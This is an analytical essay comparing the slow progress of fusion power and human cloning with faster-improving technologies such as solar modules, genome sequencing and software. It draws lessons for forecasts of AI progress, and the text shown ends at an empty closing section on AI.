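The experience rates of four energy technologies fit the overall pattern. The ten-year figures come from Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled*. Canary Media reports a 40-year average rate for wind. Ziegler and Trancik estimated the rate for lithium-ion cells in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2021).

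| Technology | Change in cost per doubling | Change in cost over a recent decade |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Falls about 20% | Fell 90% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Falls about 20% | Fell more than 90% |
| Wind power | Falls about 13% | Fell 70% (onshore) |
| Nuclear fission | Rises | No comparable figure |

France built dozens of fission reactors to a handful of standard designs, which should have lowered costs. But *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) finds no fall in cost there as more reactors were built, and gives stricter safety requirements as one reason nuclear plants became more expensive. Standardisation may therefore not be enough to lower costs when the design is so complex and the rules keep changing. Some companies now hope to make small reactors in factories, as solar panels are made, but they have not yet shown that costs will fall. Published projections for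 fusion imply experience rates of about 20 to 30%, which *Too cheap to meter?* calls infeasible given fission's record.

### Physical technologies can improve very quickly

Way and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have barely changed. Transistors and optical fibres are among the exceptions, improving by as much as 40 to 50% a year, although both are manufactured objects.

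Experts have repeatedly underestimated this kind of progress. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Anyone who assumed that heavy equipment must improve slowly would also have underestimated the decline.

Genome sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA, improved even faster. The US National Human Genome Research Institute found that the cost of sequencing a human genome in its laboratories fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, an average drop of around 44% a year. Much of the decline happened over three years, from about $7 million in late 2007 to about $30,000 in late 2010.

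Sequencing laboratories had switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, while older machines read at most a few hundred. Reading each fragment was the same small task, and a computer pieced the results together. Although DNA is biological, sequencing it doesn't require waiting for an animal to grow, and a mistake wastes some chemicals and a few days. Cloning an animal also uses DNA, but each attempt takes a pregnancy, so sequencing and cloning have little in common as engineering problems.

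### Software that slipped

Self-driving cars are the best example of software that improved more slowly than its developers predicted. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. In 2019, Tesla head Elon Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

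All three were wrong about the date. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. As of late 2026, the service is still available only in areas Waymo has chosen. Self-driving cars are therefore late, but unlike fusion power, they are already in limited use.

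Road testing takes so long because fatal crashes are so rare. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive its self-driving cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

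Strictly speaking, the company would also have to start again whenever it changed the software. In practice, companies use simulations and count minor crashes, which are more common. But a simulator contains only the situations its programmers thought of or recorded, and minor crashes are an imperfect guide to fatal ones.

One bad trial can also end a programme. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. A company that replaces the driver also takes on much of the driver's legal liability, which is a good reason to expand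 slowly.

Waymo can copy its software to a new car at almost no cost, but it has to check that the car can handle each new city's streets, weather and rules. Driving therefore needs what Malhotra and Schmidt call customisation.

### What the label "software" leaves out

Trials of these technologies suggest a different grouping from software and hardware, which would put self-driving cars with chess programs and solar modules with nuclear reactors. The entries below are rough judgements.

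| Technology | Time to a result people can trust | Cost of a failed trial | Cost of copying a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Genome sequencing | Days | Some chemicals | Moderate |
| Solar module | Days to months | Some scrapped panels | Low per module |
| Self-driving car | Months to years | Possibly a life | Low per car, higher per city |
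| Nuclear reactor | A decade or more | Billions of dollars | Close to the cost of the first |

The time it takes to get a trustworthy result seems to matter most, as the gap between the chess program and the self-driving car suggests. The second most important factor is how far engineers can improve one part without disturbing the rest, which separates solar modules from reactors even when both are well funded. Easy copying matters mainly because it lets everybody build on one success, but it can't make up for slow or dangerous trials.

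Software usually has these advantages, so the reply to the sceptics is right about much of AI research. But the same language model can have them in one use and lose them in another. When the model writes a program, a computer can test it in seconds and discard it if it fails, but when the model recommends a cancer treatment, doctors may need years to find out whether the advice was good, and a wrong answer can harm someone in the meantime.

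## Why has fusion power taken so long?

Fusion experiments are slow and expensive to repeat, yet for about 25 years they improved faster than computer chips. Then the most advanced type of machine stopped getting closer to energy gain, and its best results still date from the 1990s. A forecast that extended the trend from 1995 would have been badly wrong, so the reason the trend ended matters for AI.

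### What a fusion machine has to achieve

Most projects try to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at very high speed, so the fuel must be extremely hot. In the Sun, gravity also squeezes the fuel, but engineers can't reproduce that pressure on Earth, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fusion reactors* (2017) points out. At such high temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have broken up into charged particles. The leading type of machine, the tokamak, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

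In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would need. His conditions involve the plasma's density (n), its temperature (T) and its energy confinement time (τ), which measures how slowly heat leaks out. Multiplying them gives the triple product:

triple product = n × T × τ

Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. In 1969 the Soviet tokamak T-3 reached a density of 2.25 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre, a temperature of 0.3 keV and a confinement time of 0.003 seconds, so its triple product was about 2 × 10¹⁶.

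Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. A Q of 1 is scientific breakeven. A higher triple product usually brings a machine closer to breakeven, but two machines with the same triple product can have different gains. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) explains that a machine can make up for low density with longer confinement, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for the wrong temperature.

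### Fast progress, then a gap

T-3's results were so good that Soviet scientists invited a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature for themselves. Other countries then built tokamaks, and the records rose quickly. The table uses Wurzel and Hsu's data and gives each triple product as a multiple of T-3's.

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (T-3 = 1) | Energy gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 1 | Not listed |
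| Alcator C (US) | 1984 | 6,000 | Not listed |
| TFTR (US) | 1995 | 40,000 | 0.16 |
| JET (UK) | 1997 | 24,000 | 0.63 |
| JET (UK) | 2021 | 11,000 | 0.38 |
| SPARC (US) | 2027, planned | 310,000 | Above 1, planned |
| ITER (France) | 2039, planned | 370,000 | 10, planned |

The triple product grew about 40,000-fold in the 26 years from T-3 to TFTR, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. That is roughly 50% a year, or a doubling every 20 months, compared with 42% a year for chips, according to MIT News. TFTR still holds the tokamak record, which Wurzel and Hsu date to 1996 in their text but to February 1995 in their data table.

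The Joint European Torus (JET), near Oxford, had a lower triple product in 1997 than TFTR but almost four times the gain. One reason is that TFTR's plasma was too hot. Between about 10 and 30 keV, a higher triple product should bring a higher gain, but TFTR ran at 43 keV, where further heating raises the triple product more than the fusion rate. A machine could therefore set a record even on the field's standard measure without getting closer to producing energy.

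No tokamak in the data since 1998 has reached a third of TFTR's triple product, partly because physicists were pursuing other goals. JET's campaigns in 2021 and 2023 tested long pulses and operating methods for ITER, and one shot in 2023 released a record 69 megajoules at a gain of only 0.37. Still, at the earlier pace of improvement, a tokamak would have reached ITER's planned triple product around 2000. If ITER gets there in 2039, the average improvement since TFTR will have been about 5% a year.

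### The laser results

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) instead uses lasers to heat a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel inside. The fuel fuses in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

NIF's gain was about 0.01 in 2013 and still below 0.1 in March 2021. It jumped to 0.69 that August, when fusion in the centre of the capsule began to heat the fuel around it. In December 2022 NIF passed breakeven with a gain of 1.5, and in April 2025 it reached 4.13, releasing 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light. Gains did not rise steadily between those two dates, and one shot in October 2023 reached only 1.26.

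A gain of 4.13 is still far from a power plant because it leaves out the electricity that the lasers use, about 300 megajoules for each shot. Even the record shot gave back less than 3% of that as heat. A plant would then lose more than half of the heat in turning it into electricity. Very roughly,

electricity produced ÷ electricity used = Q × efficiency of the lasers × efficiency of the turbines

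Suppose a future plant has lasers that turn 10% of their electricity into light, far more than NIF's do, and turbines that turn 40% of the heat into electricity. It would need a gain of 25 just to power its lasers. At a gain of 100, it would produce four times the electricity its lasers use and could sell three quarters of it. Magnetic machines can heat their fuel more efficiently, so they need less gain. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) says that practical power probably requires a gain of at least 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers.

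A laser fusion plant also has to fire repeatedly all day. *In transition* (Morrow, 2026) describes a design that drops in about ten fuel targets a second, or 864,000 a day. NIF positions each target with a long arm and rarely fires more than once a day. If NIF repeated its record shot ten times a second, it would release 86 megawatts of heat, but its present lasers would use about 3,000 megawatts of electricity.

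Even a plant that produced plenty of spare electricity could lose money. A 2026 paper in the Journal of Fusion Energy proposes an "economic Q", the ratio of the money a plant earns to the money spent on it. As MIT Sloan explains, this ratio has to be above 1 for any kind of reactor. NIF was never meant to meet any of these requirements, since the US government built it mainly for nuclear weapons research.

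### Why the next tokamak took decades

A plasma holds its heat for longer if it is bigger or in a stronger magnetic field. Heninger (2025) writes in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* that existing tokamaks were never going to work as power plants, and that the next step needed a much bigger plasma or a much stronger field. With the magnets available in the 1990s, that meant building a much bigger machine, and governments chose to share the cost.

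That machine is ITER. The idea dates from the 1980s, but the partners didn't sign the agreement to build it until 2006. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that they were supposed to finish in 2016 at a cost of $6 billion. By early 2024 the official start date was 2025 and the estimated cost was about $22 billion. Later that year ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and delayed full operation with deuterium and tritium by four years, to 2039. On that schedule, tokamak researchers will have waited 42 years after JET's best result to see how a plasma of ITER's size behaves at full power.

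Stronger magnets later offered a way to make tokamaks cheaper. In 2018 a group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) to build tokamaks with a new superconducting tape. Heninger says that the tape allows magnetic fields twice as strong as ITER's, which cuts the machine's volume, and therefore much of its cost, by a factor of eight. Private investors could afford a machine of that size. CFS traces its approach to Alcator C-Mod, a small MIT tokamak with strong magnets. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) celebrates an experiment there on 30 September 2016 that set a record for plasma pressure. C-Mod ran for the last time that day because the US government had stopped paying for it.

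Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. In 1976 the US agency then in charge of energy research set out five possible levels of spending on fusion. It expected a demonstration plant by about 1990 at the highest level, and never at the lowest, which kept budgets roughly flat. Adjusted for inflation, actual budgets fell below even the lowest level after the early 1980s.

Low funding may not fully explain the delay. The 1976 dates were only forecasts, and nobody knows whether more money would have made them come true. Congress also cut spending partly because oil had become cheap and fusion still looked distant, so slow progress was both a cause and a result of low budgets. Scientific American's *Why Nuclear Fusion Won’t Solve the Climate Crisis* objects that nuclear power received 48% of US federal spending on energy research between 1948 and 2018, but that figure combines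 fusion with fission, so we can't tell from it whether fusion was well funded.

A lack of money also can't explain ITER's delay, since the project received far more than planned and still fell 18 years behind. AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* suggests that such delays may come from running large international collaborations rather than from fusion itself. CFS's first tokamak is only about two years late, which gives that idea some support. But CFS is still behind schedule, and the hardest work comes after it switches the machine on.

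### Materials and fuel

When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries away about 80% of the energy. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass straight through the magnetic field and hit the wall. A power plant needs the neutrons to heat the material behind the wall, because that heat drives the turbines. But they also knock atoms in the wall out of place and gradually make it brittle.

Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy’s Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) lists tungsten alloys, silicon carbide composites and special steels among the materials a fusion plant would need. Engineers can't yet test them properly, because no existing neutron source matches the energy and intensity of the neutrons inside such a plant. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) names a planned European test facility, IFMIF-DONES, among the projects meant to fill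 this gap.

Fuel is the other unsolved problem. Seawater contains plenty of deuterium, but tritium is scarce, so Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024) is right to call fuel effectively limitless only in the case of deuterium. Tritium is radioactive, half of it decays every 12 years, and the world's civilian stock is probably a few tens of kilograms. A plant supplying 400 megawatts of electricity would burn roughly 55 kilograms in a year of continuous running, so it would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it.

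Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will miss the lithium they are meant to turn into new tritium. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by one. Calculations suggest this will work, but nobody has run the whole system in a reactor.

These problems don't explain the gap after 1997, because no tokamak since then has produced enough fusion for long enough to wear out its walls or exhaust the world's tritium. But the problems could cause the next delay, and a high energy gain in ITER or SPARC wouldn't solve them.

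### Where SPARC and ITER stand in late 2026

CFS is building SPARC, its first tokamak, in Devens, Massachusetts. In January 2026 the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said SPARC was about 70% complete and would start up in 2027, according to *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), an article in the Los Angeles Times' business promotion section. CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* later put the figure at 75%, with operation due late in 2027. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, predicts that SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to pass breakeven.

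Investors have kept funding fusion. CFS raised another $1 billion in July, according to Proctor's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026). Private fusion companies, which now number more than 50, raised $4.5 billion in a year, according to nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026), which reposts a summary from the Financial Times.

If SPARC works, CFS plans to build a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia called Fall Line. It has applied to connect the plant to the regional grid in the 2030s, and Google has agreed to buy half of the plant's power. Even CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told CNN that it isn't certain fusion power can become a reality.

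ITER is still under construction in southern France. Its official dates remain 2034 for the start of research operations and 2039 for the start of deuterium-tritium fusion. It won't generate electricity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that even if ITER reaches its goal of ten times as much fusion power as heating power, it will fall short of a proof of principle comparable to Enrico Fermi's first fission reactor in 1942.

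### Is fusion always the same number of years away?

Physicists use the term "fusion constant" for the number of years until fusion power, which supposedly never changes. Shutaro Takeda's review of 45 publications found that expert estimates of the time remaining have shortened since the early 2000s, which gives reason to doubt that the number is constant. Turchi remembers estimates getting longer, but this is consistent with the review because he was describing the first 30 years of research and the review begins in 1985.

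Shorter estimates may not be more accurate. Experts had good reasons to become more optimistic, including the new magnets and NIF's results, but the same years produced dozens of start-ups that need to promise investors a plant within the life of a fund. We won't know whether the technical progress or the pressure to make promises matters more until the machines are finished, and so far the companies have mostly been late. Helion, an American start-up with an unusual design, said that its seventh machine would demonstrate electricity production in 2024. The machine started up, but Heninger notes that as of February 2025 Helion hadn't said whether it had produced any electricity. The company has also promised Microsoft a working plant by 2028.

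The old joke is that fusion is always 30 years away, and CFS's forecasts have followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. In late 2023 it expected to complete SPARC in 2025, about two years away. In January 2026 Paluska disputed the 30-year claim and said, "It's actually two years away." He was talking about a demonstration machine, while the joke is about power plants. Still, CFS has built most of a tokamak in the meantime, whereas in earlier decades the promised reactor existed only on paper.

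### Would fusion power get cheaper?

A working plant also has to compete with other sources of electricity. Its price will depend partly on fusion's experience rate. In March 2026 Lingxi Tang, Tobias Schmidt and two colleagues at ETH Zurich published an estimate in the journal Nature Energy. They concluded that fusion's experience rate would probably be 2 to 8%, while earlier cost models had assumed 8 to 20%. (The projections examined in *Too cheap to meter?* were more optimistic still.)

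There is no commercial fusion plant to measure, so Tang and her colleagues inferred the rate from the kind of plant that companies want to build, according to Spider's Web's *Fuzja jądrowa to ślepa uliczka. Koniec marzeń o darmowej energii* (2026). They asked fusion experts to rate the plants for size, complexity and customisation, then used the answers to compare the plants with technologies whose cost history is known. Flanakin's *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?* quotes Tang as saying there was "almost unanimous agreement that fusion is incredibly complex", which points to a low rate.

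Small differences in the rate have very large effects. If each doubling of capacity cuts cost by a fraction r, the number of doublings needed to halve the cost is

number of doublings = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − r)

| Experience rate | Doublings needed to halve cost | Growth in total capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2% (Tang's low estimate) | 34.3 | 21 billion-fold |
| 5% | 13.5 | 12,000-fold |
| 8% (Tang's high estimate) | 8.3 | 320-fold |
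| 20% (top of the earlier models' range) | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| 23% (solar modules) | 2.7 | 6-fold |

If the first plant is the 400-megawatt Fall Line and costs fall 5% each time total capacity doubles, the industry would have to build about 4,700 gigawatts to halve its costs. That is roughly half the capacity of all the world's power stations today. At 8%, it would need about 130 gigawatts, somewhat more than the present US nuclear fleet. At 2%, costs would in practice never halve. Across Tang's range, then, the prospects for fusion as a business run from difficult to hopeless.

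Observer reports modelling in which fusion reaches 100 gigawatts at a construction cost of about $7,000 per kilowatt if conditions are favourable. If rival energy sources keep expanding quickly, fusion would have to cost less than half that to reach the same capacity.

Mumgaard rejected the study in an interview with Reuters, which Flanakin quotes. He said that its authors have no connection to fusion and hadn't contacted him or anyone else building machines. He also said that CFS has reduced the cost of every component, and that future costs will depend on how quickly companies can manufacture and install plants. He pointed out that France switched to nuclear power in only two decades.

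His point about components is the stronger one, because CFS has manufacturing experience that the researchers lack. But cheaper parts may not reduce the price of a plant by as much if engineers still have to assemble them into a very complex machine. France is a poor example for his case, since it built reactors quickly but didn't make them cheaper. On the other hand, Tang's estimate rests on expert opinions about plants that don't exist, and unit size and complexity predict experience rates only loosely, so an experience rate above 8% would be surprising but not impossible.

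### Does the argument apply to AI?

Sceptics argue that forecasts of AGI deserve as little trust as forecasts of fusion power. Forecasters in the two fields do have similar incentives, but fusion forecasts have mostly been too optimistic, while AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted, far too optimistically, that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But nothing in Andrew Ng's 2016 table suggested AI's later progress in programming and mathematics.

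The funding gap between the leading AI and fusion companies was small when they were young. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compared OpenAI with the fusion company CFS. OpenAI had 770 employees, and CFS had more than 600, plus over 100 contractors. OpenAI had raised about five times as much money, mostly from a single $10 billion investment by Microsoft that year. But two or three years earlier, when OpenAI was as old as CFS was in 2023, it had raised less than CFS had by 2023. AI Impacts took this as some evidence that investors didn't value the two technologies very differently.

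OpenAI and the fusion company CFS started with similar staff and early funding but have done very differently since. Microsoft made its large investment in OpenAI when the company was seven years old and had just released ChatGPT. CFS was supposed to finish its SPARC tokamak at the same age, and AI Impacts expected success to attract similar investment, but SPARC slipped to 2027. Since the companies started out so alike, the difference probably comes from what they were building. OpenAI could use chips that other companies had already developed for other customers, while CFS had to develop its own magnets and then build a tokamak around them.

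OpenAI could also sell a product that was far from finished. A tokamak with a gain of 0.63 is useless as a power plant, but a language model that answers 63% of questions correctly may be worth paying for. AI companies can therefore use the income from one model to help pay for the next, while fusion researchers had to rely on governments for decades. This is the most important difference between the two histories. But if AGI needs some ability that present methods can't provide, companies could earn money from weaker systems for a long time without reaching AGI.

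The end of the tokamak trend should worry AI forecasters more than any other part of fusion's history. Progress stopped in the 1990s because the next machine cost more than anyone would quickly agree to pay, not because of a law of physics. AI developers also rely on ever larger and more expensive facilities, so their trend could end the same way. They can adjust more easily, though, because they can add chips in stages and use the ones they already have, while ITER can't run with half of its magnets. Fusion's materials and tritium problems have no close counterpart in AI, whose main physical inputs, chips and electricity, are already produced on a large scale.

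Heninger, who worked in fusion before turning to AI policy, also sees a cultural difference between the two fields. CFS supplies its superconducting tape to rival fusion companies, while AI companies guard their key methods and talk openly about winning a race. He thinks the difference comes from choices made in each field rather than from different incentives. He wonders whether fusion would have received more government money if its researchers had presented it as a race, as the Americans did with the Moon landing.

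A commenter on Heninger's essay raises a difference that may matter more for speed. AI systems can help design better AI systems, but electricity from a fusion plant is no more useful for designing the next plant than electricity from a coal plant. METR found that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, which suggests that AI has already begun to speed up its own development.

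## Why has human cloning not happened?

People have put less effort into cloning a human than physicists have put into fusion. Several people promised to do it around 2000. One of them, the fertility researcher Panos Zavos, later claimed to have placed cloned embryos in women without producing a baby, but no outsider confirmed this. An explanation for why there is no human clone has to cover why so few people tried as well as how hard it would be.

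### How researchers made Dolly

Almost every cell in a sheep contains the genes for making a whole sheep, but an udder cell uses only the ones it needs. Chemical tags on the DNA and its packaging keep the rest switched off. After fertilisation, an egg resets the tags on the DNA from both parents. In cloning, the egg has to do the same to the nucleus of an adult cell, and the reset is often incomplete.

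*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes how the team cloned a sheep from an adult's cell. The researchers grew udder cells from a six-year-old ewe and nearly starved the cells for five days to stop them dividing, which the researchers thought would make the nucleus easier to reset. They removed the chromosomes from unfertilised eggs of another breed, then used electric pulses to fuse each egg with an udder cell and start its development. Most embryos spent the next six days in the tied-off oviducts of living sheep. The team then moved those that had developed far enough into surrogate mothers.

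People often say that Dolly took 277 attempts, which sounds like 276 failed pregnancies. In fact 277 is the number of eggs that fused with an udder cell:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Eggs used | 434 |
| Eggs that fused with an udder cell | 277 |
| Embryos recovered from the oviducts | 247 |
| Embryos fit to transfer | 29 |
| Surrogate ewes | 13 |
| Pregnancies | 1 |
| Live lambs | 1 |

The first figure comes from Oxford University Press' *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning* and the rest from Wilmut and colleagues. The success rate was therefore 0.4% per fused egg but 3.4% per transferred embryo. Most failures happened in the first week, before any surrogate was involved.

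Many clones also died later in development. The team also cloned sheep from fetal and embryonic cells, and across all three experiments 62% of the fetuses seen on early scans died before birth, compared with about 6% after natural mating. Eight lambs were born alive, and one died within minutes.

### The predictions

In early 1998, Richard Seed wanted to open human cloning clinics within a couple of months, according to the University of Alberta's *Here's looking at me... and me... and me*. That March, WIRED presented a blond child on its cover as a clone born in 1999. Karpf points out that the story inside was fiction, though the magazine tried to make it seem real.

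Predictions of human cloning peaked in early 2001. In *(You)2*, Alexander (2001) profiled several would-be cloners for WIRED, which promised on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Michael Bishop, who ran the cloning company Infigen, told Alexander that somebody had probably done it already because it was "too bloody easy". The BBC reported that a consortium led by Zavos and the Italian doctor Severino Antinori hoped to produce a cloned baby in 12 to 24 months (Kirby, 2001, *Cloned human planned 'by 2003'*).

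In *Human cloning is the least of it*, Kurzweil (2001) had "no doubt" that human cloning would happen soon. He expected methods that worked in advanced animals to work well in people, and thought the ethical barriers were weak, if they existed at all. Kurzweil is better known for predicting that AI will reach human level by 2029.

None of these people produced a clone. In December 2002 Antinori promised a birth in January, according to Wired News' *First Baby of 2003 to Be a Clone?* (2002). Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelian religious sect, announced that December that a cloned girl had been born, but never let independent scientists test her.

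Around 2002, an essay in MIT Technology Review predicted that human cloning would spread despite opposition, as in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had, provided that somebody first made it safe. Clergy, ethicists and the American Medical Association had opposed IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 150,000.

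### What researchers have cloned since

Researchers have cloned more than 20 mammal species, according to *Epigenetic Drift and the Generational Limit of Serial Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (Cheng, Jamal and colleagues, 2026). The table shows what some of these births required.

| Animal | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sheep (1997) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
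| Cat (2002) | 87 | 8 | 1 |
| Dog (2005) | 1,095 | 123 | 2, one of which soon died |
| Crab-eating macaque, from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaque, from adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |
| Rhesus monkey (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Jersey cattle (2026) | 50 | 40 | 2 by late August, with 2 cows still pregnant |

*Derivation of embryonic stem cells from wild-derived mouse strains by nuclear transfer* gives the embryo and birth figures for cats and dogs, and Global Times' *China clones calves from 16-year-old Bull, setting new national record* (2026) gives those for cattle. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some teams transferred only their best embryos. The rhesus team started with 113 embryos, so its success rate was below 1% if all of them are counted. It also replaced the cells that would have formed the placenta with cells from an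 ordinary fertilised embryo, because cloned placentas often fail.

Human cloning has reached only the embryo stage. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that he had used more than 2,000 human eggs and faked the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon succeeded in 2013. The team wanted stem cells that would match a patient, but by then other researchers had learned to make similar cells from skin, without eggs or embryos. This removed much of the medical reason to improve human cloning.

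### Danger to mothers and children

The macaque results are the best guide to what a human attempt would involve. Cloning a living adult requires adult cells. When researchers used adult macaque cells, 22 of the 42 surrogates became pregnant, but no infant survived for long. Fetal cells gave a better result, but an adult no longer has them.

Clones carried to term can still die at or soon after birth. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports that 23.6% of the cloned piglets were stillborn and 31.4% died soon after birth. The pigs were also genetically modified, but the researchers found no link between particular modifications and abnormalities. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded around 2002 that cloning babies would be "dangerous and likely to fail". Michael West, head of a company that worked on cloned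 human cells, told Wired News that the stories of abnormal animals were "silliness", but later evidence supports the panel.

Low success rates alone don't stop people from developing a treatment. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who pioneered IVF, had about a hundred failed embryo transfers before the first IVF baby was born. But in most of those failures the woman didn't become pregnant, whereas cloning often causes late miscarriages and the deaths of newborns. Few doctors would knowingly put patients through that.

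### Slow trials

An embryologist can see within a week whether a cloned embryo is developing, but must wait for a birth to learn whether the animal is healthy. Researchers have therefore made faster progress on early survival than on healthy births. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a drug that loosens the packaging of DNA raised the share of cloned pig embryos surviving the first week from about 18% to 46%. They caution that such gains may not lead to more births. A team that cloned Jersey cattle doubled its early survival rate to 40%, but six of its ten pregnancies still failed.

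Mice have much shorter pregnancies than humans, but even with mice it took two decades to find a limit on repeated cloning. From 2005 to 2025, Teruhiko Wakayama's team in Japan cloned a mouse, cloned the clone, and continued for 58 generations, at up to four generations a year. National Geographic's *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone* reports more than 30,000 attempts and about 1,200 mice, a success rate of 4%. The rate first rose to more than 15%, then fell to 0.6% by the 57th generation, according to Antena 3's *Armata de clone din Star Wars n-ar fi posibilă*. Every mouse in the 58th generation died within days.

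In 2013, after 25 healthy generations of cloned mice, Wakayama concluded that repeated cloning could probably go on forever. He told the Sunday Times (*Mouse study shows repeated cloning causes grave genetic mutations*, 2026) that his team hadn't examined the genetic sequences in 2013. When they did, they found that mutations arose three times as often as in natural breeding and built up from one clone to the next. It took the team 13 more years to find out that they had been wrong. The mutations don't rule out cloning a person once, since the early generations were healthy.

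Cloning improves slowly because each trial takes a long time, but that doesn't explain why no human has been cloned. The thirty years since Dolly's birth were long enough for forty consecutive human pregnancies, and a determined group could have attempted many at once.

### Bans and ruined careers

In 1997 President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and by about 2002, 24 countries had banned reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted a declaration against all human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding and only 84 countries voted for it. Morrison (2025) nonetheless cites it as proof that societies can suppress a technology after it emerges.

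Official pressure had some effect. *Cult Head Predicts Human Clone in Two Years* reports that Clonaid abandoned its American laboratory after the US Food and Drug Administration warned that it wouldn't allow human cloning experiments. But the company said it had moved the work to a secret location.

Karpf thinks ordinary professional rules matter more than people realise. The biologists in WIRED's story would have had to lie to their university's ethics board and falsify their annual reports. Cloning also takes a team, and the university could fire every member, even those with tenure. The junior scientists would never find another research job. They would all be risking their careers for an experiment that would probably fail.

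Rules and the threat of disgrace don't fully explain why human cloning hasn't happened, because they don't deter everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a strong scientific consensus against doing so, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. However, he was using a technique that already worked reasonably well in human embryos, so he had a much better chance of success than a would-be cloner.

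### Few people wanted a clone

Polls at the time found that only 6 or 7% of American adults supported human cloning. An MIT Technology Review essay predicted demand from infertile couples, gay and lesbian couples, and parents who had lost a child. Most people in the first two groups could already have children with donated eggs or sperm. The essay acknowledged that bereaved parents would get a new baby with the same genes rather than the child they had lost.

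Demand for human cloning might have been greater if it had been safe, so we can't fully separate low demand from the danger. Still, animal cloning suggests that demand matters a lot. Breeders want copies of valuable bulls, some owners will pay about $50,000 for a copy of a dead dog, and researchers want genetically identical animals. People kept working on cloning for these customers despite poor success rates. China Daily's *Dog-cloning innovation cheaper, more efficient* (2026) reports a new method that should lower the cost further.

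Of the four causes, danger and weak demand seem the most important. Danger put off responsible doctors and gave governments a good reason to ban human cloning. With so few potential customers, nobody had much incentive to spend decades making the procedure safe. The bans probably discouraged some people, but they can't be the main explanation because many countries never passed one.

Cloning is therefore a poor example to pair with fusion in arguments about AI. Fusion power is late because it is hard, even though governments and investors wanted it and funded it. Human cloning was also hard, but it was illegal in many places and few people anywhere wanted it.

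### The argument about AI

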